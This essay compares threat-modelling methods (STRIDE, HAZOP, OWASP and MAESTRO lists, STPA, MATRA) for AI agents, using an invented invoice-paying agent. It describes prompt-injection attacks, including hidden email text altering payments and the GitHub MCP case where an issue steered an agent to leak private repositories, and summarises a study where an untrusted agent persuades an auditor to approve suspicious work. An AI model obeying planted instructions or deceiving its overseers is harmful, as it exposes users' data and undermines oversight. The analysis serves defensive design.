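*STRIDE GPT*, a tool discussed in the SE Radio episode *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and STRIDE GPT* (2024), keeps STRIDE's six original categories. A user describes an application or supplies its code, and a language model writes the threat model. Version 0.15 added support for agents by including OWASP's lists of agentic and LLM risks and assigning each agentic risk to a STRIDE category. It also looks for design features such as persistent memory or multiple agents and applies a set of known threats to each.

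These additions are also containers, because the agent-specific threats come from published lists. A language model could suggest a threat that is on none of those lists, but neither the lists nor STRIDE's six categories would have led it there. Independent researchers do not appear to have tested how many threats the tool finds or misses.

The change log for *STRIDE GPT* describes an automated analysis that missed part of a system. When the tool analysed crAPI, a test application from OWASP, its planner received an alphabetical sample of the files. Folders early in the alphabet filled the available space, so the plan left out two of the six services. The tool never applied its six threat categories to those services, but it still reported the analysis as complete.

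Version 0.20 samples from the whole folder structure and records what happened to each planned part, including whether the tool ran out of budget, hit an error or skipped it. Previously, a part whose analysis had crashed looked the same as one with no threats. HAZOP draws the same distinction between full recording and recording by exception. Version 0.20 also checks that any code it quotes as evidence exists in the file, which can catch an invented quotation but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one.

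### Can "misunderstanding" work as a guideword?

In *Agentic AI Security*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, Novack (2025) proposes STRIDE+LM, which adds "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding" to STRIDE. (The article sometimes writes STRIDE+ML, but the letters do not refer to machine learning.) Novack applies the scheme to 25 threats from OWASP's LLM and agentic lists and places seven of them in the new categories. By his count, the other 18 fit the original six categories.

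Novack works for Aiceberg, which helps businesses explain their AI systems' decisions, and he recommends explainability as central to governing agents. He therefore has an interest in stressing these two categories, but they still deserve consideration on their merits.

Lack of accountability means that an agent acts without clear governance or ownership, so it is hard to tell who is responsible. This differs from repudiation, in which a particular party denies what it did. A company can have perfect logs and still have nobody in charge of its agent. Accountability depends mostly on how the company organises itself, so a team would learn little by checking for it at every arrow in a diagram.

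"Misunderstanding" is more promising. Novack uses it for undesirable assessments that a model makes because it lacks context or because someone has interfered. It does not require an attacker, and it gives a team something new to check wherever the model reads something. The invoice agent might mistake a reminder for a new invoice, apply a memory note to the wrong supplier, or read a tool's "payment pending" message as a failure and pay again. A team can also use the word to consider whether the human approver might misunderstand the agent's request.

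Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* suggests a way to make such a word more precise. It advises teams to identify what they need to protect, including the correctness of responses and the integrity of an agent's actions. A team could then look for violations of each property at each element, just as STRIDE treats disclosure as a violation of confidentiality. But Microsoft does not turn these properties into new STRIDE categories, and for agents with access to tools, it refers readers to OWASP's list.

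Judging a property such as correctness also requires a standard. The developers can specify that a payment must match the amount and account on an approved invoice, so a misunderstanding there is easy to recognise. They would find it much harder to specify the correct interpretation of an email that says, "Please handle this one the same way as last time."

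## One agent analysed with every method

The invoice agent's developers can state what a correct payment request contains, but not what a correct supplier email contains, so the interface between the model and the payment tool is a good place to compare HAZOP with the threat lists. The agent is invented, and none of the bodies behind these methods has analysed it. The worksheet, matches and counts below are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably disagree with some of them.

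### Setting up the four analyses

The HAZOP treats each of the agent's six interfaces as a node. Each node has one parameter, the message that passes, so the eleven guidewords give 6 × 11 = 66 cells. A real study would use more parameters. The IEC, which publishes the HAZOP standard, suggests that it can help to describe a node as an input from a source, an activity performed on that input, and an output to a destination. A team could also split the payment request into amount, account, invoice number and time, which would give 4 × 11 = 44 pairs at that interface alone, before the team removed meaningless pairs such as MORE account number.

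The answer to five of OWASP's six questions is yes, because the agent plans its own steps, uses stored memory, calls a tool, logs in to a payment service and needs a human approver. The answer to the sixth, about multiple agents, is no, which leaves 14 of the 17 threats.

MAESTRO's 2025 version has 55 entries. The team sets aside the five on marketplaces and the seven on AI security agents, which leaves 43. The 2025 version is a safer basis for comparison than the newer ten-layer version because the Cloud Security Alliance released the newer one for peer review.

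A STRIDE diagram of the agent could show two external entities (the supplier and the approver), two processes (the agent and the payment tool), one data store (the memory) and six data flows. The per-element table then gives

2 × 2 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 6 = 37

prompts. Three of them fall on the payment request itself: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

These totals are a poor measure of coverage because the units differ in size. One STRIDE prompt, tampering with the payment request, covers five of HAZOP's cells.

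### Eleven ways for a payment request to go wrong

The design intent might read as follows. For every valid invoice, the model sends the payment tool exactly one request, on the due date, with the amount owed, the supplier's verified account and the invoice number. If the amount is above 1,000 euros, the request reaches the tool only after the approver has said yes.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause without an attacker | Possible deliberate cause |
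|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No payment: the model sends no request | The scaffold shortened the history and dropped the invoice | Someone floods the agent with fake invoices |
| MORE | Overpayment | The model overlooks the comma in "980,00" and requests 98,000 euros | Hidden text in an email inflates the amount |
| LESS | Underpayment | The model leaves out the tax | An insider plants a false discount in the memory store |
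| AS WELL AS | An extra payment besides the correct one | The tool times out and the model tries again | The supplier sends the same invoice under a new number |
| PART OF | A partial instruction, without the invoice number | The tool's description does not mark the number as required | Hidden text tells the model to omit it, so the payment is hard to trace |
| REVERSE | A refund claim in place of a payment | The model mistakes an invoice for a credit note | Someone forges a credit note |
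| OTHER THAN | Payment to another payee | Two suppliers have similar names | An email gives false bank details |
| EARLY | Payment weeks before the due date | The model takes the invoice date for the due date | Hidden text marks the invoice as urgent |
| LATE | Payment after the due date | The model reads 4/3 as 3 April instead of 4 March | Someone slows the agent with huge attachments |
| BEFORE | Payment before approval | The scaffold releases requests when the approval step times out | Hidden text persuades the model that approval is unnecessary |
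| AFTER | Payment after the supplier has cancelled the invoice | The cancellation arrives while the request awaits approval | A supplier cancels and reissues an invoice at the last moment, hoping to collect on both |

Each guideword names a kind of deviation but not its cause, so the team can record both an accident and an attack as causes of the same deviation. The IEC calls deviations "triggering devices" that help the team imagine how something might happen and what would follow, but the causes in the table came from general knowledge of payments and language models. A team of accountants or fraud investigators would probably have thought of other mistakes and attacks.

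Some safeguards work whatever the cause. The payment tool could refuse any account missing from a verified list of suppliers, which would stop both the false bank details and some mix-ups between similar names, though not a mix-up between two suppliers on the list. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to derive such rules. It first applies STPA to an agent's workflow, including unintended tool calls, such as one that overwrites important records. It then turns the resulting safety requirements into formal rules about where data may flow and in what order the agent may use its tools. The paper argues that safeguards based on a model can make agents more reliable but cannot guarantee safety.

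For the invoice agent, a rule that blocks payments above 1,000 euros without an earlier approval for the same invoice would deal with BEFORE. A second check for cancellations, just before the money leaves, would deal with most of AFTER. A rule that inspects payment requests cannot detect a missing one, so the developers would need a separate check for NO and LATE, such as a daily list of unpaid invoices.

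The rule for MORE also needs a comparison figure from a source other than the model. If the model reads "980,00" as 98,000 and the rule compares the payment with that reading, the two figures will agree. The payment of 98,000 would still go to the approver, but if the model read "9,80" as 980, the payment would stay below the threshold and nobody would see it.

### What the published lists match

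The next table compares the same eleven deviations with the published entries. An entry without brackets describes the deviation or a similar failure in another system. An entry in brackets covers the deviation only through its broad definition. "Attacker" means that the entry assumes an attacker, and "either" means that at least one passage allows for a failure without one. STRIDE has no entries below its six categories, so the last column gives the nearest category, which may apply to the request or to the agent that sends it.

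| Guideword | OWASP version 1.1 | MAESTRO (2025) | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | T4 Resource Overload: attacker | Denial of service: attacker | Denial of service: attacker |
| MORE | T2 Tool Misuse: attacker | (Tool misuse: attacker) | Tampering: attacker |
| LESS | T1 Memory Poisoning: attacker | (Tool misuse: attacker) | Tampering: attacker |
| AS WELL AS | T1: attacker; T5 Cascading Hallucination: either | (Tool misuse: attacker) | Spoofing: attacker |
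| PART OF | (T2: attacker) | (Integration risks: either) | Tampering: attacker |
| REVERSE | (T2: attacker) | (Tool misuse: attacker) | Tampering: attacker |
| OTHER THAN | T15 Human Manipulation: attacker | (Tool misuse: attacker) | Tampering: attacker |
| EARLY | (T2: attacker) | (Tool misuse: attacker) | None |
| LATE | T4: attacker | Resource hijacking: attacker | Denial of service: attacker |
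| BEFORE | T6 Goal Manipulation: attacker; T7 Misaligned Behaviors: either | Privilege escalation: either | Elevation of privilege: attacker |
| AFTER | (T2: attacker) | (Tool misuse: attacker) | None |

Of the 33 cells, 31 contain a match, but in 27 of those every matching entry requires an attacker. In all eleven rows, the HAZOP worksheet lists a cause that does not require one.

Some matches are less obvious. LESS matches OWASP's example of an AI travel agent that an attacker taught to treat chartered flights as free. AS WELL AS matches T1, whose description mentions attacks on short-term memory that make an agent repeat sensitive operations. The description of T5 includes an agent that mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, after which other agents act on the mistake. LATE matches MAESTRO's entry on attackers who mine cryptocurrency on a company's servers and so slow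 down the company's agents. MAESTRO's entry on privilege escalation refers to "an agent or attacker", so it is one of the few entries that explicitly allow for an agent acting alone.

OWASP's invoice fraud scenario, in which an attacker swaps a vendor's bank details, matches OTHER THAN almost exactly, but OWASP lists it under T15 because a trusting user makes the transfer. A team reaches T15 by answering "yes" to the question about human engagement. If the company removed its approver and let the agent make every payment itself, the answer would become "no" and the team would no longer reach the scenario, even though the fraud would be easier. T2 and T6 would still cover the fraud in general terms.

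The table is biased towards HAZOP because its rows are HAZOP's guidewords. A table with OWASP's threats as rows would show gaps in the guidewords instead.

### Five hundred seats instead of one

An attacker-dependent entry can combine a deviation with one of its possible causes. The clearest example is OWASP's booking scenario, in which an attacker manipulates a call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In HAZOP, this is the guide word MORE applied to the number of seats, with an attacker as the cause. The same deviation could occur without an attacker if the model put a flight number in the quantity field or a customer typed 500 by mistake.

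A team that starts from the scenario will look for ways to manipulate the call, while one that starts from MORE will first consider the most seats an agent should be able to reserve and then look for causes.

The difference matters less if the defence is the same. OWASP's recommended measures against tool misuse include checking calls before execution, limiting how often an agent can use a tool and setting clear operational boundaries. A limit of ten seats per booking would stop the attacker, the confused model and the careless customer. OWASP also advises teams to flag an agent that uses the same tool repeatedly within a short time, which it says may indicate an attack. This check would also flag the invoice agent if it retried a payment after a timeout.

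The recommended defence works less well for other deviations. Against T15, OWASP suggests monitoring the agent's behaviour, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to print links and filtering out manipulated responses. None of these compares the account number with a verified record. If the model confuses two suppliers with similar names, it produces an ordinary payment request to a real supplier, which a filter for manipulation would not detect. The developers would have to anticipate this mistake to choose the right check.

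The short descriptions of 13 of OWASP's 17 threats assume an attacker or a compromised agent, so the assumption extends well beyond this interface. The other four (T5, T7, T8 and T17) could also cover failures that involve neither. One example under T8 is a logging fault that leaves a regulated company with incomplete audit trails.

OWASP's descriptions of T7 differ on whether an attacker causes the behaviour. The summary table describes harmful strategies that develop "without direct malicious input", but the longer description under the decision path begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or the model's tendency to get around constraints. The worked examples also differ. A smart-home agent approves suspicious access requests because it puts users' convenience first, without any attacker shaping that preference. In the office-assistant and expense-claims examples, an attacker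 causes the misaligned behaviour, so someone who read only those two could take T7 for another form of attack.

About ten of MAESTRO's 55 entries need no attacker, depending on how strictly one reads them. They include biased security agents, misleading descriptions of what an agent can do, and sensitive data that leaks into logs through misconfiguration. Such a leak is a concern for the invoice agent, whose logs could contain every supplier's bank details.

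Huang criticises the older frameworks for failing to capture how AI systems react to unexpected or malformed inputs. But the closest threats he lists, adversarial examples (inputs someone crafts to fool the model) and input validation attacks, don't cover a badly scanned invoice from an honest supplier.

The contributors chose this emphasis, and the list format does not require it. All nine threats in OWASP's expense-claims example involve an attacker. agentic-threat-modeling's case study of a similar agent, based on OWASP's later guide to multi-agent systems, has seven numbered findings, and five of them need no attacker. Two of the five are the inconsistent decisions and outdated rules mentioned earlier. In the other three, the agent skips a validation step because of a flaw in the workflow, someone accidentally leaves the agent's credentials in a code repository, and the agent applies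 the default policy to an employee whose department has its own.

A team could encounter any of these in the agent's first month of use. It could also find most of them with guidewords, for example by applying NO to the validation step or OTHER THAN to the policy.

### What guidewords would suggest poorly

The lists are much better at supplying causes that only an experienced attacker or defender would know. One example is identity theft, where someone steals the invoice agent's access token and sends requests straight to the payment tool. AS WELL AS leads the team to consider an extra request, but a team studying the interface between model and tool will naturally look for reasons why the *model* sent it. To think of a stolen token, someone has to know that agents often hold long-lived tokens and that these leak. A team without that knowledge can get it from OWASP's T9.

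Poisoned dependencies are even harder. OWASP describes an office assistant that silently loads a prompt template from a remote source. An attacker has altered the template, so the assistant suggests steps that leak customer data during routine work. If the invoice agent loaded its standing instructions this way, the result at the payment tool might be OTHER THAN, a payment to the wrong account, but those two words don't point to a file the agent downloaded at start-up.

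Guidewords also do poorly with deliberate multi-step attacks. In OWASP's expense-claims example of memory poisoning, an attacker submits a series of fraudulent claims, each slightly different from the last. The agent flags the early ones but gradually learns to treat the pattern as normal. Because each change is small, a team that checks one message at a time might not recognise any of the claims as a deviation.

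ASEMS Online lists HAZOP's focus on single failures as a disadvantage. That focus is easier to defend for accidents than for attacks. If two independent faults each affect one payment in 1,000, they will coincide in about one payment in a million. An attacker who can cause both faults will make them coincide on purpose, so the low probability gives no protection.

The worksheet can miss theft of information. If someone copies a payment request on its way to the tool, the correct request still arrives on time and none of the eleven deviations occurs. STRIDE covers this threat directly under information disclosure. A HAZOP team could identify it by adding "destination" as a parameter, since the guide word AS WELL AS would then cover a request that also goes somewhere else.

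Even then, the team might not realise that the payment itself could leak information. OWASP's office assistant leaks data through a calendar invitation that it sends to the attacker. The invoice agent could do much the same by paying an attacker one cent and writing another supplier's bank details in the payment reference. An analyst who has read the calendar example is far more likely to notice this.

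None of this counts against HAZOP when a team uses it for its original purpose. ASEMS Online describes the method as effective for technical faults and human errors, and does not mention attackers. The IEC describes a HAZOP as an addition to sound design based on experience, such as codes of practice, and warns against using it as a substitute. A threat list also records experience, so a team that used guidewords alone would be ignoring the IEC's advice.

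Cause-neutral methods can find deliberate attacks as well as accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also applies STPA's four types of unsafe command to an AI tool of the kind it describes, treating the language model, the checking software and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis produced accidental hazards, such as a model call that never reaches the log and a report that goes out while errors remain unresolved, and a deliberate one, in which someone tampers with the description of a system to steer the tool's analysis. The analysts presumably already knew about this kind of manipulation, so they could find the attack without a separate list of threats.

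### What the publishers claim

None of the main publishers states that its list of threats is complete. OWASP describes its decision path as a way to identify and assess "the threats described in our agentic threat model", which covers only threats already on the list, and it plans to keep reviewing the threat landscape. Its later guide calls the list OWASP's "master agentic threat taxonomy", but "master" could mean only that other documents refer to it.

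Huang promises more for MAESTRO, which he introduces as a way to fill the gaps in six older frameworks and to identify risks "across the entire AI lifecycle". That phrase describes how widely a team should look, without guaranteeing what it will find. He closes by calling the work iterative and inviting readers to contribute.

As the earlier statements showed, Microsoft sometimes describes STRIDE as determining the threats "automatically" and sometimes admits that a team cannot prove its system secure. For HAZOP, the strongest wording on coverage comes from the Ministry of Defence guidance. The standard instead makes the study leader responsible for ensuring comprehensive coverage through "logical, analytical thinking", so a person still has to achieve the coverage, with the guidewords only as an aid.

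Other people tend to make stronger claims about the lists. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*, a guide on a commercial site, presents OWASP's list, MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS as together "the most complete map available" of what can go wrong with autonomous AI. They may well be, but such a map can still have large gaps. The guide counts 15 threats from OWASP and 39 from MAESTRO's seven layers, whereas OWASP's current edition has 17 and Huang's article has 50 in the layers alone. By contrast, agentic-threat-modeling warns that a team that stopped at OWASP's original 15 threats would miss, among other things, outdated rules and agents that run out of control.

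### From "every threat treated" to "every hazard identified"

A list of threats can seem complete even if its publisher never claims that it is. If the invoice agent's team works through the 14 relevant threats and writes "addressed" beside each, an auditor or the team's own manager may conclude that the team has identified every hazard, even though the list may omit some.

The inference from "we have treated every listed threat" to "we have identified every hazard" needs at least four premises:

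1. The list covers all the agent's parts and the interactions between them.
2. Its vocabulary covers every deviation and every cause.
3. Each part has a known intent, so that the team can recognise a departure from it.
4. The list is current.

If any one of them fails, the team can treat every entry and still miss a hazard. The analysis could omit the route by which notes get into the memory store. HAZOP practitioners know this problem well, and Primatech recommends extra "global" nodes for the whole process, because a study of individual nodes may omit some scenarios. Alternatively, nobody may have decided how the agent should interpret "handle this one the same way as last time", or attackers may have recently found a new method.

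The eleven deviations can test only the second premise, and the published lists fail that test because they miss most of the causes. For ten of the eleven, the worksheet contains an ordinary mistake that OWASP's matching entries do not describe. The exception is the extra payment, because T5 allows for an agent that builds on its own error. T7 allows for payment before approval without an attacker, but it concerns a model that gets around the rule, whereas the scaffold's timeout causes the failure in the worksheet. MAESTRO and STRIDE describe the causes no better than OWASP does.

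HAZOP has the opposite weakness. Its guidewords cover nearly every deviation of a single, well-defined message, but they include no causes, so the team has to identify causes such as the stolen token and the poisoned template from its own knowledge.

The comparison is arguably too strict. OWASP defines tool misuse (T2) as any case in which attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools, which would cover all eleven deviations whenever an attacker caused them. If OWASP dropped the word "attackers", T2 would also cover the mistakes, and the premise would hold, at least for this interface.

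But the team could then no longer justify marking the entry as treated. A limit on a quantity is enough to deal with an attacker who inflates it, but to show that it has dealt with every possible misuse of a tool, the team would already need to know all the misuses, which the list was supposed to identify. Broader entries make the second premise easier to satisfy, but they make it harder to establish that the team has treated every listed threat. Narrow entries are easier to mark as treated but can leave gaps between them. HAZOP's OTHER THAN and STRIDE's "tampering" are both broad entries.

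A team can get more from the two approaches by using guidewords to generate deviations, then checking the threat list for deliberate causes of each one, and finally looking for ordinary mistakes. For "payment to another payee", the deliberate causes could include a false account number in the memory store (T1), someone posing as the supplier (T9), and a corrupted update to the payment software (T17). The team would find the mix-up between similar names when looking for mistakes.

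Checking all 66 cells against 14 threats would mean 924 combinations, so most teams would do this only for the deviations that could do the most harm. They would probably find more hazards than with either method alone, but they could not claim to have found every cause, because the threats and the mistakes both come from what somebody already knows.

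## Failures that arise between components

A team that combines guidewords with a threat list still studies one interface at a time. This makes some failures hard to see, because each tool works as its developers intended and the harm comes only from combining them.

### A leak through tools that worked

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents such a case. The security company connected an agent to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories, and used a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The data moved in three steps:

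1. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues, and one of them contained an attacker's instructions.
2. The agent read the private repositories, which the user's account allowed.
3. It wrote what it had found into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The leaked details included the user's salary. Reading private files and writing to a public repository are each safe alone, but an agent that does both can leak private data. Invariant Labs says the leak required neither a compromised tool nor a flaw in the server's code, so GitHub could not fix it with a patch. The company sells a scanner for such data flows and has an interest in publicising them, but Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, an independent press report, gives the same account of the cause.

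In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the demonstration, Willison calls the underlying combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The invoice agent has all three, since it has access to suppliers' bank details, reads emails from strangers, and can write text into a payment reference.

This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues by email what the appointment is for. The tools that list events and send email both work correctly.

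Asking a human to approve each step offers limited protection. The program in the GitHub demonstration asks users to confirm every tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many switch to "Always Allow". Even an attentive approver who sees one call at a time can still miss a failure that arises from a combination of calls, just as an analyst who studies one interface at a time can miss a failure that spans several.

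### 190 pairs from 20 tools

MAESTRO lists five cross-layer threats and OWASP lists three multi-agent threats, but neither gives a procedure for finding other interactions between components. OWASP's question about multiple agents would not lead a team to the GitHub case, because that case involved a single agent. The entry on goal manipulation would, but it doesn't cover the calendar agent's mistake.

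STRIDE has a similar weakness when a team applies it to each component separately. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a review of a company's AI assistant. The email intake has authentication, the document search filters its inputs, access to the model is restricted, and the tools check permissions, so every component passes. An attack can still run through all four without breaking any of them. Schneider recommends applying STRIDE to the whole path, but the team must first identify that path.

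With n tools, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Order also matters, because reading a private file before posting publicly is dangerous and the reverse usually isn't.

| Tools | Pairs | Ordered pairs | Ordered chains of three different tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 6,840 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 117,600 |

Even these figures depend on how the system is divided into components. The GitHub tools all came from one server, so a team that counted servers as components would have found one component and no pairs.

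*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) projects that about 4% of pairs of skills (add-on packages that give an agent new abilities) are risky in combination, even though both skills passed when checked alone. The study began with 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub. It tested 211,575 pairs, which suggests that 651 skills passed on their own. A scanner compared each pair with ten forbidden patterns and flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22%. Human reviewers, with help from language models, then audited a sample and judged 18.2% of the pattern matches to be real risks. The paper used this rate to project the total of some 8,600 risky pairs.

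At that rate, an agent with 20 tools would have about eight risky pairs. The rate could well differ for tools a developer chose to work together, and the scanner could find only risks that fit its ten patterns. The study still shows that checking skills individually misses real problems and that a crude check of pairs produces mostly false alarms.

Checking every pair of tools would still not be enough. Suppose one tool reads private files, a second reads public web pages and a third sends email. An attack that depends on all three of Willison's properties needs all three tools, so a team that examined only pairs would miss the complete route. Twenty tools form 1,140 groups of three, even without counting the different orders in which the tools could be used.

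*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that two safe skills can form an unsafe combination, although if a combination is safe, each skill in it must be safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives an example in which two agents reach a forbidden capability by pooling what they have, though neither can reach it alone. A diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to one other cannot represent this, because the forbidden capability requires both starting capabilities at once. The counterexample, which the paper describes as minimal, rules out a general guarantee that safe components make a safe system, but it does not show how often real systems fail this way.

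*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that permission policies normally check one tool call at a time, so a series of authorised calls can add up to more access than anyone meant to grant.

### How STPA reaches a combination

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the harm and asks which commands could bring it about. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps. Applied to the repository agent, they might go as follows:

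1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that outsiders learn something private, and the hazard is private data in a place that outsiders can read. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, namely that the agent must not put private data there.
2. It draws the control structure. The user instructs the agent, the agent commands the reading and writing tools, and the tools send back results.
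3. It checks each command against STPA's four types of unsafe command (missing, harmful when given, mistimed, or of the wrong duration). Writing to a public repository becomes an unsafe control action *when the agent has read private files in the same session*.
4. It develops loss scenarios that explain how this could happen. An attacker could have planted instructions, the user could have asked for a public summary of "all my projects", or the designers could have assumed that reading and writing were separate permissions with no effect on each other.

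The third step of STPA identifies unsafe control actions, which Mylius defines as control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. That context can include what other tools did earlier. Unlike a list of components, STPA therefore has a place to record dangerous combinations of tool actions.

The four types ensure that the team considers whether writing to a repository could cause harm, but someone still has to think of the context, in this case the private files. The fourth step also relies on imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. He saw a need for this seven years after the handbook, which suggests that the original step left a lot to the analyst.

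### STPA on a frontier AI company

Mylius's June 2025 study applies the four steps to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and wants to stop it from sending confidential code outside the company. Mylius describes 14 entities in the system, including two monitoring models, a human auditor and the team that can shut the agent down. He lists six losses, shows four of 18 hazards, and develops one loss scenario for each of four unsafe control actions.

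In one scenario, the team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails and nobody checks the result. In a third, the agent persuades an auditor to approve suspicious work. The delayed shutdown can happen even when every component works, because the people in charge of the shutdown control have conflicting goals. A threat list that covers only the agent's software would probably miss this.

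The study shows what STPA can produce, but it is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. The safety case was a sketch not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps were to be expected. Mylius did not run a HAZOP on the same system for comparison, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also assumed that a list of hazards already existed. Because he worked at the system level, he could trace what follows if the agent deceives an auditor but could not explain why the model would do so.

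Cost is a common objection to STPA. In response, Mylius points to a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result supports using STPA on large software services, though Google's engineers knew their own system in detail. Mylius recommends a similar trial inside an AI company.

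### From losses to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues, in January 2026, took the smaller calendar agent, which has three tools: one lists events, one changes them and one sends email. They adapted the first part of STPA by starting with the people affected. They asked what each person values, turned each value into a possible loss, and looked for behaviour that could cause it. The user values privacy, and the other people at a meeting value prompt notice of changes. This produced two requirements, which they then turned into rules that software can check:

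| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Emails contain only essential details and no private reasons unless the user authorises them | No email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient |
| Everyone invited hears promptly about a change | One email to each participant must directly follow every change to an event |

A program outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some flows, requiring others, allowing safe ones automatically, and asking the user about the rest. This requires every tool to have labels showing what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and how far to trust its output. The Model Context Protocol currently makes such labels optional.

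Labels remove the need to check every pair of tools. If everything derived from a private file is labelled private, and no public tool accepts private data, these two rules cover every route from the file to a public tool, including routes nobody has listed. A developer with 20 tools then has to label 20 tools instead of inspecting 190 pairs. Invariant Labs instead suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped the GitHub leak, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories, and as written it would not stop the agent from emailing the private data.

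Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the framework in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The guarantee covers only the model, for sequences up to the chosen length, and depends on the labels being right. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They also limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because they consider it too hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

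*SPA* (August 2026) takes the labelling idea further. The result of each step inherits the strictest confidentiality and the lowest trust of any of its inputs, and one unsuitable input is enough to block a tool call. This makes it difficult for private data to leak after the model has rephrased it. It could also make an agent less useful, since a single private document can restrict everything the agent produces from it.

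STPA removes the need for a published list of threats, and it does not assume that a component has failed or that an attacker is present. Of the four premises behind a claim of complete coverage, it mainly strengthens the one about vocabulary. It still depends on the analysts' map of the system, because it examines only the commands shown there. It also depends on the losses they list at the start. If nobody had thought of privacy, the analysis would not have produced the rule about private data in emails.

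### Attack trees and MATRA

An attack tree also starts from the harm, but breaks it down into the steps that would cause it. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. The GitHub leak needs both a way to influence the agent and a way to get data out, so the tree connects two parts of the system that a component list would treat separately.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete risk assessment around such trees. The analyst first uses a data flow diagram to identify the system's assets, such as a customer database. The system's owners then rate how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed or became unavailable. For each serious outcome, the analyst draws a tree, using catalogues from OWASP and others to find attack techniques and the diagram to find where an attacker could use them.

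The scoring uses three levels, low (1), moderate (2) and high (3). The likelihood of an outcome is

L = min over objectives (max over routes to that objective)

because an attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but must achieve all of them. Risk is the likelihood multiplied by the impact.

Van hamme and colleagues tried this on a realistic but invented deployment of OpenClaw, in which a developer who runs a small booking platform uses the agent to answer customers' emails, run commands and query the live database. They identified seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact, and considered four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. They give detailed scores for three of the outcomes.

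| Outcome | Source | Initial risk | Risk after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | Malicious customer | 9, very high | Still 9 with a sandbox; 3 with restricted email recipients and filtered links as well |
| Database overload stops bookings | Competitor | 9, very high | 3 with limits on queries |
| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | 6, high | 3 with read-only database access |

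The sandbox cuts off network access for commands that the agent runs, but data can still leave through the messaging tool, which operates outside the sandbox. A team that only sandboxed the command tool would have protected one component without reducing the risk of a leak. The other two controls reduce the likelihood of getting data out to low, which brings the total to 1 × 3 = 3, even though a customer can influence the agent as easily as before.

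The accident begins with an ordinary request to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels paid bookings too, and other software then tries to issue refunds. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that analysts should assess accidents as rigorously as attacks.

The MATRA score for the accident is somewhat too high. The owners rated accidental corruption of the database as moderate and deliberate corruption as high, but MATRA gives each outcome the highest rating across all sources. With its own rating, the accident would score 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 6. The score also doesn't account for a drawback of the proposed control, which is that an agent with read-only access cannot cancel bookings. The other control mentioned, having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, would preserve that function.

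All these scores are expert judgements, and nobody attacked a running system to check them. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues. They argue that gaps are at least easy to locate, since a newly discovered technique has an obvious place in the tree. They also warn that the formula may underestimate risk when there are several moderate routes, because five score the same as one. MATRA has so far covered only a single agent.

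### Boundaries that the model sets at run time

STPA, MATRA and STRIDE all need a diagram, and some practitioners doubt that a diagram can show where an agent's trust boundaries are. The Cloud Security Alliance article that Huang co-wrote about the scanning tool TITO argues that these boundaries "aren't static" because the model's behaviour determines them at run time. In response to one message, the model might direct the agent to read a file, query a database and send the result to an outside address, and each action crosses a different boundary.

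The article illustrates this with a scan of a five-tool agent. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats were unchecked crossings of a trust boundary. Each was of only medium severity, but together they meant that data went unchecked all the way from the user to the database.

The criticism is right about the path but overstates the difficulty. The model chooses among flows that the developers made possible by giving it tools and permissions, so analysts can draw them all and assume that the agent will use the worst one. This works for the calendar agent, which has three tools, but works badly for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because its possible flows are practically unlimited. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), which sorts 470 published security advisories into ten architectural layers, finds that scattered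 trust boundaries let attackers chain weaknesses across layers.

Rules that software checks at runtime address part of this problem. *SPA*, for instance, applies the same security label to both branches of a plan because it cannot determine in advance which one the agent will follow.

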